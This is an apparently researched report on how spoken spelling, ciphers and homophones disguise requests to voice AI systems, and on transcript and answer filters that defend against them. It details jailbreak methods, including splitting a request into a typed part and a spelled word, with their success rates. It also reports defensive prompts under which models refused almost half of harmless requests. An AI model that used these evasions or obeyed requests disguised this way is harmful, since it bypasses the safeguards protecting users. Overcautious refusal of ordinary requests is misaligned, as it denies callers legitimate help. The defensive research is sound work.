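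**Base64** is case-sensitive, so if the speaker spells "Z2FyZGVu" without announcing the capitals, its seven letters could be capitalized in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Announcing the case of every letter raises the number of spoken items from 8 to 15, and the recognizer must then transcribe "capital Z" either as those words or as an uppercase Z.

Recognizers make many capitalization and punctuation errors in ordinary prose. When Mansoor and colleagues counted these as mistakes, error rates for speech in a quiet room rose from 3.9–13.6% to 8.8–22.8%. Capitals are harder to recover in a Base64 string, which lacks the sentence structure and names that indicate where they belong in prose.

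The damage also depends on the kind of error. One wrong symbol in Base64 damages at most two characters of the decoded text. A missing symbol shifts everything after it, so the rest of the message decodes to nonsense. With ROT13 or plain spelling, a missing letter leaves the rest of the message readable.

Most published results on codes come from typed prompts, and many of the models are now old. Besides the 2023 cipher tests on GPT-4 and Claude, *The TIP of the Iceberg* (2025) tested ten typed encodings, including Morse, Base64 and a phonetic alphabet, on GPT-4o and several Llama models. Successful phonetic-alphabet attacks took an average of 6.4 queries on GPT-4o, compared with 3.7 for plain text, and 6.7 on Llama 3, compared with 1.0. These averages leave out failed attacks, so they don't show which approach worked more often, but they do suggest that encoding a request didn't reduce the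 number of queries needed.

Current text models can probably decode more than those could, but that is little evidence about speech. A brief search found no test in which someone read such ciphers aloud to a recent voice system, though one may exist. For now, the predictions in the table are based on arithmetic and on how recognizers treat ordinary letters and numbers.

### The time it takes

Spelling "garden" aloud takes about three seconds, compared with about half a second to say it, so long codes soon become impractical. In Base64, "How do I water my garden today" becomes 40 symbols, 34 of them letters. If the speaker also announces the case of each letter, there are 74 items to say, which takes 37 seconds at half a second each. Even if each item were transcribed with 99% accuracy, all 74 would be right only 48% of the time. The speaker could save time by announcing only changes of case.

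*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen and colleagues) converted text jailbreaks into speech and measured how much longer the spoken versions were. The prompts were stories, role plays, examples and translations, not ciphers, but speech lengthens both.

| Prompt | Duration | Tokens as audio | Tokens as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 41 s | 1,175 | 118 |
| DAN | 56 s | 1,688 | 194 |
| ICA | 57 s | 1,567 | 193 |
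| Multilingual | 136 s | 4,082 | 497 |

Speech needed eight to ten times as many tokens as the same words in text, and used about 29 tokens per second of audio. At that rate, SpeechGPT's 512-token limit allows about 18 seconds of speech, or about 35 letter names. End-to-end models that use an encoder like Whisper's often stop at 30 seconds, or about 60 letter names. The limit matters less for a cascade, which can process a longer recording in segments, but a segment may end in the middle of a code.

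Pauses between characters cause trouble sooner than total length does, because a voice system can mistake them for the end of what the caller is saying. In a forum post titled *Amazon Connect Lex Integration*, a developer reports that a Lex bot stops listening before callers have finished flight numbers such as "A-F-1-2-3". This is one person's complaint, but the mechanism is plausible. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Zoom's recognizer normally ended a segment after 600 milliseconds of silence, and a caller reading an unfamiliar code could easily pause longer.

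These limits greatly affect a fully encoded request but barely affect a single spelled word. The two main studies of spelling attacks spelled out only the harmful words.

### Spelling one word to Gemini 1.5 Pro

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested spelling on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts text and audio together. They had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 50 harmful questions from AdvBench until each contained a single harmful word. They removed that word from the typed question and supplied it separately. They also typed instructions for the model to work out the missing word and answer the completed question, with some wording from an earlier attack to discourage refusals.

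In the main condition, Google's TTS software spelled the missing word aloud. In one comparison the voice said the word normally, and in another the letters were part of the typed prompt. The team also typed the plain questions with no jailbreak wording. They made five attempts per question, ran the whole experiment three times and averaged the results. These are the attack success rates:

| How the word reached the model | Share of questions | Share of attempts |
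|---|---|---|
| Plain typed question | 0% | 0% |
| Letters typed | 27.33% | 10.53% |
| Word spoken | 62.67% | 35.87% |
| Word spelled aloud | 70.67% | 43.20% |

Moving the letters from text to speech raised the share of questions by 43 percentage points. Speaking the whole word accounted for 35 of those points, and spelling it aloud added the other eight, or four questions out of 50. Most of the gain therefore came from using audio, where Gemini's safeguards were apparently weaker.

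Audio alone wasn't enough either. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues gave Gemini 350 harmful questions, each spoken in full, with a short typed request for detailed steps. Gemini gave a harmful answer to only 1.81% of them. The comparison is loose because the questions came from a different collection and the prompt lacked the jailbreak wording, but it suggests that the attack worked by splitting the request in two. The typed half contained no harmful word, and the spoken half was a single word outside any sentence. Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that Gemini's safety filter treated both inputs as harmless.

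If every attempt on every question had an independent 43.2% chance of success, matching the overall rate, at least one of five attempts would have succeeded on about 94% of the questions. The measured figure was 70.67%, so the attack worked repeatedly on some questions and rarely or never on others.

An automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, graded the answers. Its agreement with human graders on Gemini's answers was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may have slightly inflated the rates, but this is unlikely to explain a 43-point gap.

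This system took text as well as audio, and the instructions arrived as text. Typed instructions can have a large effect. The team also tested Qwen2-Audio on the 350 spoken questions, and adding the short typed request for detailed steps raised the share of questions that got a harmful answer from 25.43% to 56.67%. An attacker who can only speak would have to say the instructions too, and those spoken instructions would pass through the same recognizer or audio encoder as the spelled word.

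In a cascaded system, the text model would receive the spelled word as letters in a transcript. The study's nearest match is the "letters typed" row, with harmful answers to 27% of the questions instead of 71%. If the recognizer joined the letters into the plain word, the filter would receive the whole request in readable form. The 71% figure therefore probably doesn't carry over to cascades, although 27% is still concerning.

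### Spelling and phonemes in HarmGen

Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested spelling on newer commercial models. Its five attacks, together called HarmGen, aim to make a model read hateful sentences aloud in a synthetic voice rather than answer a question. Guangke Chen, the lead author, also led *AUDIOJAILBREAK*.

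Three of the attacks supply the harmful words as audio and the rest of the sentence as text. The audio contains the whole word in one attack, the word spelled aloud with 50 milliseconds of silence between letters in another, and its phonemes, the separate sounds that make up the word, in the third.

The clearest results come from testing OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio on Ethos, a collection of 413 hateful English comments from YouTube and Reddit. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried each sentence ten times. The model refused 87.0% of attempts when they typed the whole sentence, 97.9% when they supplied it as audio, and 35.2% when they spelled only the harmful words aloud.

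For the main comparison of attacks, the team kept only sentences that the model had refused in all ten typed attempts, so that large drop should be measured from a typed refusal rate of 100% by construction, not from 87.0%. For some models, they also left out sentences with more than one harmful word. An attempt without a refusal isn't always a success, because the model sometimes failed to recognize the word in the audio.

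The pattern resembles the Gemini result. GPT-4o-mini-audio and Gemini 1.5 Pro both resisted harmful requests well when they heard whole sentences, but much less well when the harmful word was separated from its sentence. Some open models were more vulnerable to speech alone. In tests by Yang and colleagues that included a similar typed request for detailed steps, Qwen-Audio gave harmful answers to 44% of typed questions and 77% of spoken ones. Both spelling attacks needed typed input alongside the audio, which a phone line or smart speaker doesn't accept.

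HarmGen covers five commercial models, but only GPT-4o-mini-audio and Alibaba's Qwen-omni-turbo could take the spelling and phoneme tests. Two others don't accept audio, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Live couldn't interpret the spoken, spelled or phonetic words. The prompts may have caused this failure, since Gemini 1.5 Pro had managed a similar task a year earlier. If the limitation was real, it protected Gemini 2.5 Live only because the model couldn't understand the requests, just as failing to read ROT13 protected GPT-4 in 2023.

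Spelling a word aloud usually worked better than saying it or reading its phonemes, and it combined well with a text attack that scrambles word order. On GPT-4o-mini-audio and Ethos, the refusal rate was 75.5% with scrambling alone and 13.6% with spelling added. The final recording still had to contain the real words, so a check on the text the model produced with its speech caught between 57% and 93% of the attacks.

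Models had more difficulty with phonemes than with spelling. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the same sounds can correspond to more than one word, and because models have probably encountered far fewer recordings of people reading phonemes than of people spelling. To make the attack work, the team had to type a list of candidate words for the model to choose from. The attack still worked when the list contained only the correct word, but in that version a simple search of the typed prompt would have found the harmful word.

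## Homophones and sound-alike words

Some disguised words sound exactly like the plain word. Speech can undo such a disguise, but it can also create one.

A sound-alike misspelling such as "flowr" may get past a text filter, but reading it aloud and transcribing it usually restores "flower". In most accents, though, "flower" also sounds like "flour", so the recognizer may write "flour" instead, which is spelled correctly but isn't the word the speaker meant.

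| A writer who means "flower" types | Text filter receives | Transcript after reading aloud |
|---|---|---|
| flowr | flowr | flower, unless the context suggests baking |
| flour | flour | flour or flower, depending on context |
| flower | flower | flour or flower, depending on context |

The last two rows sound the same, so an attacker who wants "flour" in the transcript can only change the context.

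### How context chooses a spelling

The prior decides, as it did with "garden" and "gardin". But here both words are common, so the prior changes from one sentence to the next:

- "Stir two cups of ___ into the butter."
- "She picked a ___ and put it in a vase."

Suppose "flour" is 1,000 times more likely than "flower" in the first sentence and 1,000 times less likely in the second (the odds in this example are invented). The recognizer will nearly always transcribe both correctly.

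"Add the ___ to my list" gives much less context for choosing between "flower" and "flour". If "flower" is even slightly more probable, greedy decoding will choose it every time, so limited context tends to produce one default spelling rather than a random mixture.

Now suppose the two words are equally likely in that sentence, but the conversation so far has been about cakes, which makes "flour" 50 times likelier. A speaker who means "flower" will probably get "flour". If the speaker adds "for the vase", and those words favor "flower" by 200 to 1, the combined odds are:

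flower : flour = 200 / 50 = 4 to 1

That gives "flower" an 80% chance, assuming the two clues are independent. But a greedy decoder writes "flour" before it reaches "vase", although its encoder has already processed the whole segment and may have passed on some information from the later words. Beam search can delay the choice until the end of the sentence.

### Skill squatting and nonsense commands in 2018

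Early smart speakers often had to recognize a name with almost no context. Amazon's Alexa opens a third-party app, called a skill, when a user says the skill's name. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) asked whether an attacker could register a skill under the name that Alexa would mistakenly transcribe when a user said another skill's name.

One study took recordings of 60 Americans saying 188 single words and sent each recording to Alexa 50 times. Alexa transcribed the word correctly 68.9% of the time. For each of 24 words, it was wrong more than half the time, and most of its mistakes were the same error. Eight of those 24 common errors were homophones, such as "sale" for "sail" and "cell" for "sell". Five of the eight were names, such as "Maine" for "main" and "Boyle" for "boil", so the default spelling isn't always the ordinary word.

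The team then used half of the speakers to find predictable errors and the other half to test the attack, in a developer environment closed to the public. Of 27 decoy skills, 25 opened at least once when a speaker asked for the real one. "Cell" opened every time in place of "Sell", and "Sale" opened 95% of the time in place of "Sail". But "Boyle" never opened in place of "Boil", even though Alexa had transcribed about 94% of the recordings of "boil" as "Boyle". A homophone error in free transcription may therefore disappear when the software chooses from a list of names.

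Accents also affected the results. A skill called "Pen" opened in place of "Pin" for 26% of requests by speakers from the US Midland region, compared with 10% overall. A test with only one speaker could therefore miss sound-alikes that work for other speakers.

Kumar and colleagues also predicted errors for words outside their original recordings by swapping sounds that Alexa often confused, and were right for 3,606 of 12,869 words. They suggested that Amazon check whether a new skill's name sounds like an existing one before approving the skill. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022), a later defense, secured 90.8% of the skills a user would need, with a false acceptance rate of 19.8%.

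Skill squatting targets an innocent speaker, whereas the speaker in a jailbreak is the attacker. The finding that many transcription errors are predictable applies to both, so an attacker can say a word to a voice product beforehand and learn which spelling it writes by default.

Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, tried to hide commands from people instead of from a filter. They changed the consonants at the start of each word in five commands to make rhyming nonsense, so "turn on light" became phrases such as "purn hon klight". They needed about 2,000 tests with audio files to find 15 phrases that triggered the intended action. They then combined these with nonsense versions of "Hey Google" and played the 225 combinations through a phone's speaker. Four worked, but not reliably when replayed.

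Of 17 people who gave valid answers, three recognized one command. The others heard nothing meaningful or something unrelated, such as "hands off the yacht".

The assistant's language model probably helped the attack, because matching one nonsense word to "turn" made the rest of a familiar command more likely. But the transcript then contained the command in ordinary words, which a filter could read. So even if such nonsense hides a command from people in the room, it is a poor way to get a forbidden word past a transcript filter.

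### Recognizers that use the conversation

Recognizers have since become better at using meaning to choose between words. *Robust Acoustic and Semantic Contextual Biasing in Neural Transducers for Speech Recognition* (Fu, Sathyendra et al., 2023) describes work at Amazon Alexa on lists of names and rare words. Matching the audio to such a list gives homophones about equal weight, so the team added a language model that compares each entry with the words transcribed so far. In one example, "what is laser beam latest video" became "what is laser beam's latest video". The language model and a change to how the system matched sounds together reduced word errors on Amazon's general test set by 7.9% relative to the earlier list-based system.

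Some newer recognizers are built on large language models (LLMs). *PAC* (Fu, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained to use pronunciation and to distinguish homophones in context, and reports that it made 30.2% fewer word errors in English than existing LLM-based recognizers.

Names remain difficult for speech recognizers. In tests reported in *PARCO* (He, Sawada and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary recognizer had a 26.6% error rate on English names. Their system reduced it to 14.2% using a list that contained the right names and 1,000 decoys.

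The most direct test of context comes from Gao, Tian and Suo (2026), in *HearInContext*, who also use "flour" and "flower" as an example. They made 1,100 synthetic English recordings of sentences that make sense with either of two or more homophones. They then gave several recognizers the same recording with different conversation histories, each supporting one of the words. These are the shares of cases in which the transcript contained the word that the history supported:

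| Conversation history | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | VibeVoice | Seed-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 39.9% | 38.4% |
| Implies the word | 73.7% | 69.7% | 61.0% |
| Contains the word | 90.8% | 91.6% | 74.1% |

With no history, a recognizer can't score much above 50%, because one transcript can't match two different words. Qwen3-ASR scored 44%, so it nearly always wrote one of the possible homophones, but nothing in the audio indicated which one counted as correct. An unrelated history reduced its score slightly, to 41.4%.

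Gao and colleagues' design also measures how well a misleading topic would work, though they weren't studying attacks. The recording stays the same, so a history about baking should push the transcript toward "flour" whatever the speaker meant. Some of the 73.7% are words the recognizer would have written without the history. Even if it got all of those right, the history must have produced the other spelling at least 48% of the time.

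An attacker can supply some of that history. When the context contained only the user's earlier messages, Qwen3-ASR still wrote the supported word 70.9% of the time. Those messages were error-free text, though, and a real attacker's earlier speech would have to be transcribed. Saying "flour" first wouldn't reliably put that spelling into the history, because the recognizer could write "flower" instead. Getting the assistant to write "flour" in a reply might be more reliable.

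Extra training raised Qwen3-ASR's score with implied context from 73.7% to 85.1%. That makes ordinary transcripts more accurate but probably also makes the recognizer easier to steer. Systems that transcribe each utterance without history avoid this risk, but they will use a default spelling more often.

### What the text model can still recover

Suppose the transcript reads "I want to give my sister a flour for her birthday". A filter that searches for "flower" finds nothing, but the text model will probably use the rest of the sentence to recognize "flour" as a mistake and suggest roses. A learned filter might also correct the word if it has enough language ability.

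It is hard for an attacker to find context that misleads the recognizer but not the text model. If the whole conversation is about cakes, the text model will also read "flour" as flour and give an answer about baking.

However, the two components don't always receive the same context. A recognizer may work on a short segment with little or no history, while the text model usually receives the whole conversation. A caller could say the ambiguous word in a short sentence and make its meaning clear in a later message. The recognizer will already have written "flour", but the text model can reinterpret it. A filter that checks each message separately might not flag either message.

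If the operator tells the text model to expect transcription errors, it may be even more likely to make the correction. The instruction is sensible for ordinary callers, who need the assistant to handle these errors.

Language models are very good at recovering the standard form of unusual English spellings. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) tested several models on this task. Most got every spelling right, and only the small Gemma 2-2b-it scored below 90%. A phonetic respelling that survives transcription is therefore unlikely to confuse the text model. Replacing one real word with another is a harder test, because "flour" in place of "flower" doesn't look like a misspelling.

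*Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested models on 1,684 Chinese puns in which one expression replaces another with exactly the same pronunciation. The models had to identify the pun word and give the expression it had replaced. All of them found the pun word more than 90% of the time, but they were much worse at recovering the original expression. People got nearly everything right.

The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, generally did better than people at giving the pronunciation of single characters. They had more difficulty using that knowledge to find another word with the same sound, though newer models may do better. These results suggest that a homophone could also make a jailbreak fail by hiding the meaning from the text model as well as the filter.

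### Homophone disguises in written Chinese

Mandarin has so many homophones that people routinely use them to make jokes and avoid moderation. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 posts with sound-alike replacements from the social network RedNote, half offensive and half harmless. They sorted the replacements into four types. The last column is a prediction, because they tested only written posts.

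| Replacement | Posts | Likely result when someone reads it aloud |
|---|---|---|
| A different Chinese character | 352 | Often the commoner character if the sounds match exactly |
| Latin letters | 87 | Ordinary characters for a full phonetic spelling, letters for initials |
| Digits | 32 | A digit or a character, depending on context and number formatting |
| A mixture | 29 | Depends on the parts |

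Language models missed many of the offensive posts. GPT-4o caught 43.6% of them and wrongly flagged 6 of the 250 harmless ones. Qwen2.5-72B caught the most, 58.8%, but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered the share it caught to 37.2%, while adding the text in pinyin, the standard romanization of Mandarin, raised it to 50.0%.

One post appeared to say "This building is sheltered from the wind", but it sounded like an insult meaning "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o called the sentence an ordinary description. In a similar example from *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025), GPT-4o found nothing toxic about a phrase meaning "Korean rocket" that stood for "traitor".

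Reading such posts aloud would affect exact homophones and near-homophones differently. If the disguise and the original sound identical, the recognizer has to choose between them and will often output the more common form. Many disguises are only near-homophones, usually because the tone is different. In the building sentence, pronouncing the written tones makes a transcript about a building more likely, while using the tones of the insult makes the insult more likely to appear.

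Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition*, came close to testing whether transcription removes homophone substitutions. They collected 80 written jokes based on sound-alikes, converted them to speech with TTS and transcribed them with Qwen3-ASR. The transcripts kept about 31% of the unusual characters when the joke relied on an exact homophone, compared with 61% when the sounds differed slightly.

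These were jokes rather than harmful requests, and the recordings total only about five minutes. Even when a character was lost, the recognizer could have written something other than the original expression.

A larger test by Jin and colleagues on ordinary Mandarin supports the explanation that recognizers tend to output common forms. Character error rates rose from 6.4% on common homophones to 24.7% on uncommon ones for Whisper, and from 2.2% to 13.6% for Qwen3-ASR. Giving Qwen3-ASR a description of typical kinds of wordplay raised the share of unusual characters it kept only from 40% to 45% across all 80 jokes.

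On Chinese social media, people often disguise "垃圾" ("rubbish") as the similar-sounding "辣鸡" (literally "spicy chicken"). *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) reports that the disguised version is now more common there than the original. The tones differ, which can help a speech recognizer tell the two apart. But a recognizer whose training text came largely from social media might still transcribe a spoken "rubbish" as "spicy chicken".

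## Checking transcripts for what remains hidden

Spelled letters, phonetic alphabets and spoken ciphers can all reach the transcript intact. In a cascaded system, the operator can search the transcript for them before the text model answers. The table lists the checks in order, with "garden" as the blocked word.

| Step | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the raw and the formatted transcript | Letters and numbers that formatting changed | Words the recognizer got wrong |
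| 2. Rejoin spelled letters | G A R D E N, G-A-R-D-E-N | Badly garbled letters, and ciphers unless the software also decodes them |
| 3. Turn phonetic alphabets into letters | Golf Alfa Romeo Delta Echo November | Alphabets the caller makes up |
| 4. Compare suspect words by sound | gardin | Reversed words, synonyms, real words written by mistake |
| 5. Judge the whole request | Plainly worded harmful requests, and odd words that the context explains | Some stories and other persuasive framing |
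| 6. Judge the answer | Harmful answers, however the caller disguised the request | Answers in code, or harm spread over several answers |

The software should make these changes only to copies of the transcript, because the original is still needed for tasks such as booking a customer called Gardin under the right name.

### Undoing the spelling

Formatting can make a disguised word easier or harder to find. A word spelled as alphabet positions is easy to decode when the transcript has separate number words, but harder once software runs the digits together. A blocked phone number is easier to match once it's formatted. Whisper produces only one version of the transcript, so the operator needs rules for both styles.

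The operator also has to choose when to run the check. OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* describes a service that returns partial text as speech arrives and a final transcript for each turn. A filter can start on the partial text, but "G A R" looks harmless until "D E N" arrives. A speaker who pauses halfway may split the word across two turns, so the filter should also search the last few turns joined together.

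To recover spelled-out words, the software can join any run of three or more single letters, ignoring spaces, hyphens or periods between them. Requiring three letters avoids most false matches on the words "a" and "I". The software can also convert common mistranscriptions of letter names, such as "gee" for G and "are" for R, and the usual leetspeak digits, so that "G four R D three N" becomes "garden".

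A joined string like "TNEQRA" isn't a word, but the software can try all 25 alphabet shifts, reverse the original string, and search the 26 results for blocked words. Long words rarely cause false matches. There are 26⁶, or about 309 million, possible six-letter strings, so with 200 blocked six-letter words, this search would falsely match about one in 59,000 random six-letter booking codes.

For phonetic alphabets, the software looks for a run of at least three code words and takes their initials. One or two aren't enough, because words like "golf," "hotel" and "November" also appear in ordinary requests. "M as in Mary" is also easy to decode, since the caller says the letter first.

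Improvised alphabets are much harder to detect. The initials of "Great apples ripen during early November" spell "garden", and no list of code words would catch that. However, the text model probably won't read the initials unless the caller asks it to, and the later check on the whole message can use that request as a clue.

Some operators ask for a transcript with fewer corrections. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) includes a sample insurance prompt that tells the model to keep mispronunciations and to write spelled letters exactly as the caller gave them, as in "M-A-R-I-A". This helps with policy numbers such as "56B5-12C0", but it may also preserve "gardin", which a recognizer would normally correct. Operators who use such a prompt therefore need sound matching more.

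### Matching by sound

Sound matching converts each word into a code for its pronunciation and compares the codes instead of the spellings. Three common methods differ in how much detail they keep:

- **Soundex**, devised for indexing surnames, keeps the first letter and turns the next consonants into digits, with similar consonants sharing a digit. In "garden", R is 6, D is 3 and N is 5, so the code is G635.
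- **Metaphone** uses rules of English spelling to write a rough consonant skeleton. It treats a hard G as K and D as T, so "garden" becomes KRTN.
- **Phoneme conversion** writes out every sound, including the vowels. The software looks the word up in a pronouncing dictionary, or predicts the sounds if the word isn't there. It then counts how many sounds it would have to change, add or remove to turn one word into the other.

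These are the results for some words that might appear in a transcript. The phonemes are for an American accent, and those for "gardin" are a guess:

| Word | Soundex | Metaphone | Phonemes | Differences from "garden" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden | G635 | KRTN | G AA R D AH N | 0 |
| gardin | G635 | KRTN | G AA R D IH N | 1 |
| Gordon | G635 | KRTN | G AO R D AH N | 1 |
| carton | C635 | KRTN | K AA R T AH N | 2 |
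| guard | G630 | KRT | G AA R D | 2 |
| greeting | G635 | KRTNK | G R IY T IH NG | 5 |

All three methods catch "gardin". But Soundex also matches "greeting", Metaphone matches "carton", and even the phoneme count can't separate "gardin" from "Gordon".

The software should therefore compare only suspect words, such as those missing from both a dictionary and a list of names. If "garden" is blocked, the software would check "gardin" but skip "Gordon" and "carton". It would also miss any real word the recognizer wrote in place of "garden". Homophones would be missed too, because a filter that blocked "flower" by sound would also flag "flour" in recipes.

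Converting words to phonemes requires few special tools. For their HarmGen attacks, Chen and colleagues converted harmful words using a public dictionary from Carnegie Mellon University, and software for words the dictionary didn't contain. A defender can use the same tools to recognize harmful words.

### False alarms from ordinary callers

Suppose a company's callers spell out 20,000 names, email addresses and booking codes a day, and ten of those strings hide a blocked word. The operator could use any of three rules (all the numbers here are invented):

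| Rule | Harmless strings flagged | Hidden words caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything spelled | 19,990 | 10 of 10 | 0.05% |
| Join the letters and flag matches with blocked words, including by sound | 200 | 9 of 10 | 4% |
| Send those matches to a filter that judges the whole request | 10 | 8 of 10 | 44% |

The second rule wrongly flags only 1% of harmless strings, but there are about 2,000 harmless strings for every hidden word, so nearly all its flags are mistakes. Under the third rule, the filter is assumed to clear 95% of those mistakes and miss one more hidden word. More than half of the remaining flags are still wrong, so the voice agent should ask the caller to rephrase instead of ending the call.

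The mistakes would also affect the same people repeatedly. If the software compares every spelled string by sound, the name of a customer called Gordon will match "garden" each time she spells it. Exempting known names fixes this, but it gives an attacker a list of strings that the filter ignores.

Short blocked words cause false alarms because they turn up inside longer strings by chance. A three-letter word can start at four places in a six-letter code, so a random code contains a given one with a probability of about 4/26³, or 1 in 4,400. With 50 such words on the list and 5,000 codes a day, the filter would raise about 57 false alarms a day. Matching short words only against the whole string removes nearly all of these, but a caller could then evade the filter by adding a letter.

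### Judging the whole request

The next filter, usually a language model trained to label harmful requests, should receive the original transcript, any words the earlier steps restored, and enough of the conversation to interpret them.

In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) built a filter of this kind. Whisper large v3 transcribes the audio, and a small language model called TextGuard labels the transcript as safe or as one of 15 types of harm. A separate classifier, SoundGuard, checks the audio itself for things a transcript leaves out, such as a child's voice or gunfire.

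A text filter trained only on clean writing may do worse on transcripts, which contain recognition errors and can lack punctuation. Kang and colleagues therefore converted their training text to speech with TTS and transcribed the speech. Training on these transcripts raised TextGuard's accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% on one set of recordings and from 93.2% to 95.9% on another, removing 35% to 40% of its errors. They designed this training for ordinary recognition errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about spelled words. But an operator could use the same method with their own recognizer, adding spelled words and phonetic alphabets to the training text.

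AudioGuard's text filter, TextGuard, did about as well as Gemini 3 when Kang and colleagues scored content alone on their main speech test, with 93.6% against 93.4%. The full system had a larger lead in the paper's main comparison, averaging 87.1% accuracy across seven test sets, while Gemini 3 averaged 74.0% as a judge of the audio. On speech, however, that comparison required a judge to identify both the harmful content and the type of voice or the celebrity speaking.

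TextGuard, which was trained only on English examples, is also weaker in other languages. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into a number where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for English, 0.69 for French and 0.56 for Hindi.

AudioGuard averaged 1.4 seconds per recording, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 and 2.5 for GPT-Audio. The comparison favors AudioGuard because the team ran it on their own graphics card and reached the other two over the internet. In a cascade, the extra delay could be much shorter than 1.4 seconds, since the system has to transcribe the speech anyway.

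An operator has some room, but not much, to lower the filter's threshold to catch more disguised requests. Kang and colleagues tried several thresholds for the whole system, where a higher threshold requires more confidence before raising an alarm. Average accuracy on their own tests was 86.6% at 0.5 and stayed above 80% at 0.3 and 0.7, but fell to 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9.

The cost to ordinary callers is clearer in a comparison by Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*. They tested two defenses on ten open models that take in audio, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. VoiceShield is a classifier built on Whisper that blocks harmful recordings before the model receives them. It classifies the audio and doesn't search a transcript. The other defense is a prompt that tells the model to be careful. The first six rows show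 attack success rates as shares of harmful requests, averaged over the ten models:

| | No defense | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request inside a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 20 different speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
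| Up to 20 altered recordings | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield nearly eliminated the most direct attack but barely affected the one that varied accent, emotion, language and other features of the voice. The prompt worked better against most attacks, but with it the models refused almost half of the harmless requests. Those requests came from a safety benchmark, so a company's usual callers might get fewer refusals.

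VoiceShield took 0.14 seconds per request. For requests that every model refused, it shortened the average wait from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because a blocked request never reached the slower model.

None of these attacks relied on spelling, and a transcript filter would have different weak points. It might do better against attacks that change only the voice, since many different recordings of a sentence can produce the same transcript, but it has no such advantage against attacks that use a story, because transcription preserves the wording.

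### Judging the answer

A disguised request can still produce a readable answer. If a caller spells "garden" in a cipher and the model explains how to plant one, the explanation will normally be in plain English, so the answer filter can evaluate it even if every earlier check failed.

Peng and colleagues filtered only the answers in JALMBench. They tried to transcribe the requests with a basic speech recognizer, but couldn't get accurate transcripts because some recordings had added noise or changes in speed and pitch. Many of those altered recordings still jailbroke the models, so a recording can be too distorted for a filter's recognizer but clear enough for the model being attacked.

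They compared two answer filters, Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, with three defensive prompts. These are the results for both filters and the strongest prompt, averaged over 12 models. Attack success rates are shares of requests, averaged over plain requests and eight attacks:

| Defense | Attack success rate | Accuracy on a spoken quiz |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 40.3% |
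| Llama Guard 3 on answers | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| Azure on answers | 43.1% | 40.1% |
| AdaShield prompt | 34.1% | 34.0% |

Filtering answers barely reduced accuracy on the quiz, while the AdaShield prompt reduced it by about six percentage points. But the quiz covers general knowledge, so it is a weak test for false alarms on medical, legal or other sensitive questions.

Peng and colleagues also gave Llama Guard a placeholder in place of the user's request. Without the request, an answer such as "Yes, twice a day should be enough" can't be judged. A cascade has a transcript of the request, so its answer filter should receive that transcript along with the answer.

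HarmGen is a purer test of filtering the output, because the answer has to contain the hateful words. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to check the text that GPT-4o-mini-audio produced with its speech. These are the detection rates for each attack:

| How the attacker supplied the harmful content | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Sentence split into harmless-looking pieces | 85% |
| Words in scrambled order | 72% |
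| Words in scrambled order, correct order restored | 93% |
| Harmful word spoken | 80% |
| Harmful word as phonemes | 82% |
| Harmful word spelled aloud | 57% |

The 93% depends on the defender recovering the original word order. Spelling had the lowest detection rate, possibly because the model sometimes got the letters wrong and produced a different word. If so, some of the missed recordings would also be less harmful.

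Chen and colleagues suggest storing the text of several consecutive outputs and checking it together to catch the split sentences. A voice assistant's filter should do something similar if a caller asks for an answer one piece at a time. It should also rejoin letters and convert phonetic alphabets in the answer, because a caller can ask the assistant to spell its reply.

Chen and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen-omni-turbo filtered both inputs and outputs when they tested it. They were surprised that OpenAI's models didn't check the text this way.

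### When the transcript is only a side record

All the checks on the request assume that the filter and the model receive the same words. In an end-to-end system, the model responds to the audio, and any transcript comes from a separate source. Even if the model forms something like a transcript internally, a filter has no access to it.

OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes voice conversations without a speech-to-text step. A developer can request a transcript of the user's speech, but OpenAI leaves this off by default and describes the transcript as guidance, not a precise record of what the model heard. A separate recognizer produces it while the voice model prepares its answer, so according to OpenAI it can arrive before or after the response. If a developer attaches a transcript to an audio message, OpenAI keeps it for reference but doesn't send it to the model. Microsoft's Azure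 version follows the same specification, except for how developers name the transcription model.

The transcript can therefore differ from what the voice model recognizes. In an example from OpenAI, the transcript reads "I had otoo accident", while the voice model correctly recognizes "auto accident". A filter that searched this transcript for "auto" would find nothing.

One remedy is for the developer to switch off automatic turn detection and request an answer only after a filter has approved the transcript. This restores the order of a cascade, but it delays every turn, and the transcript can still be wrong.

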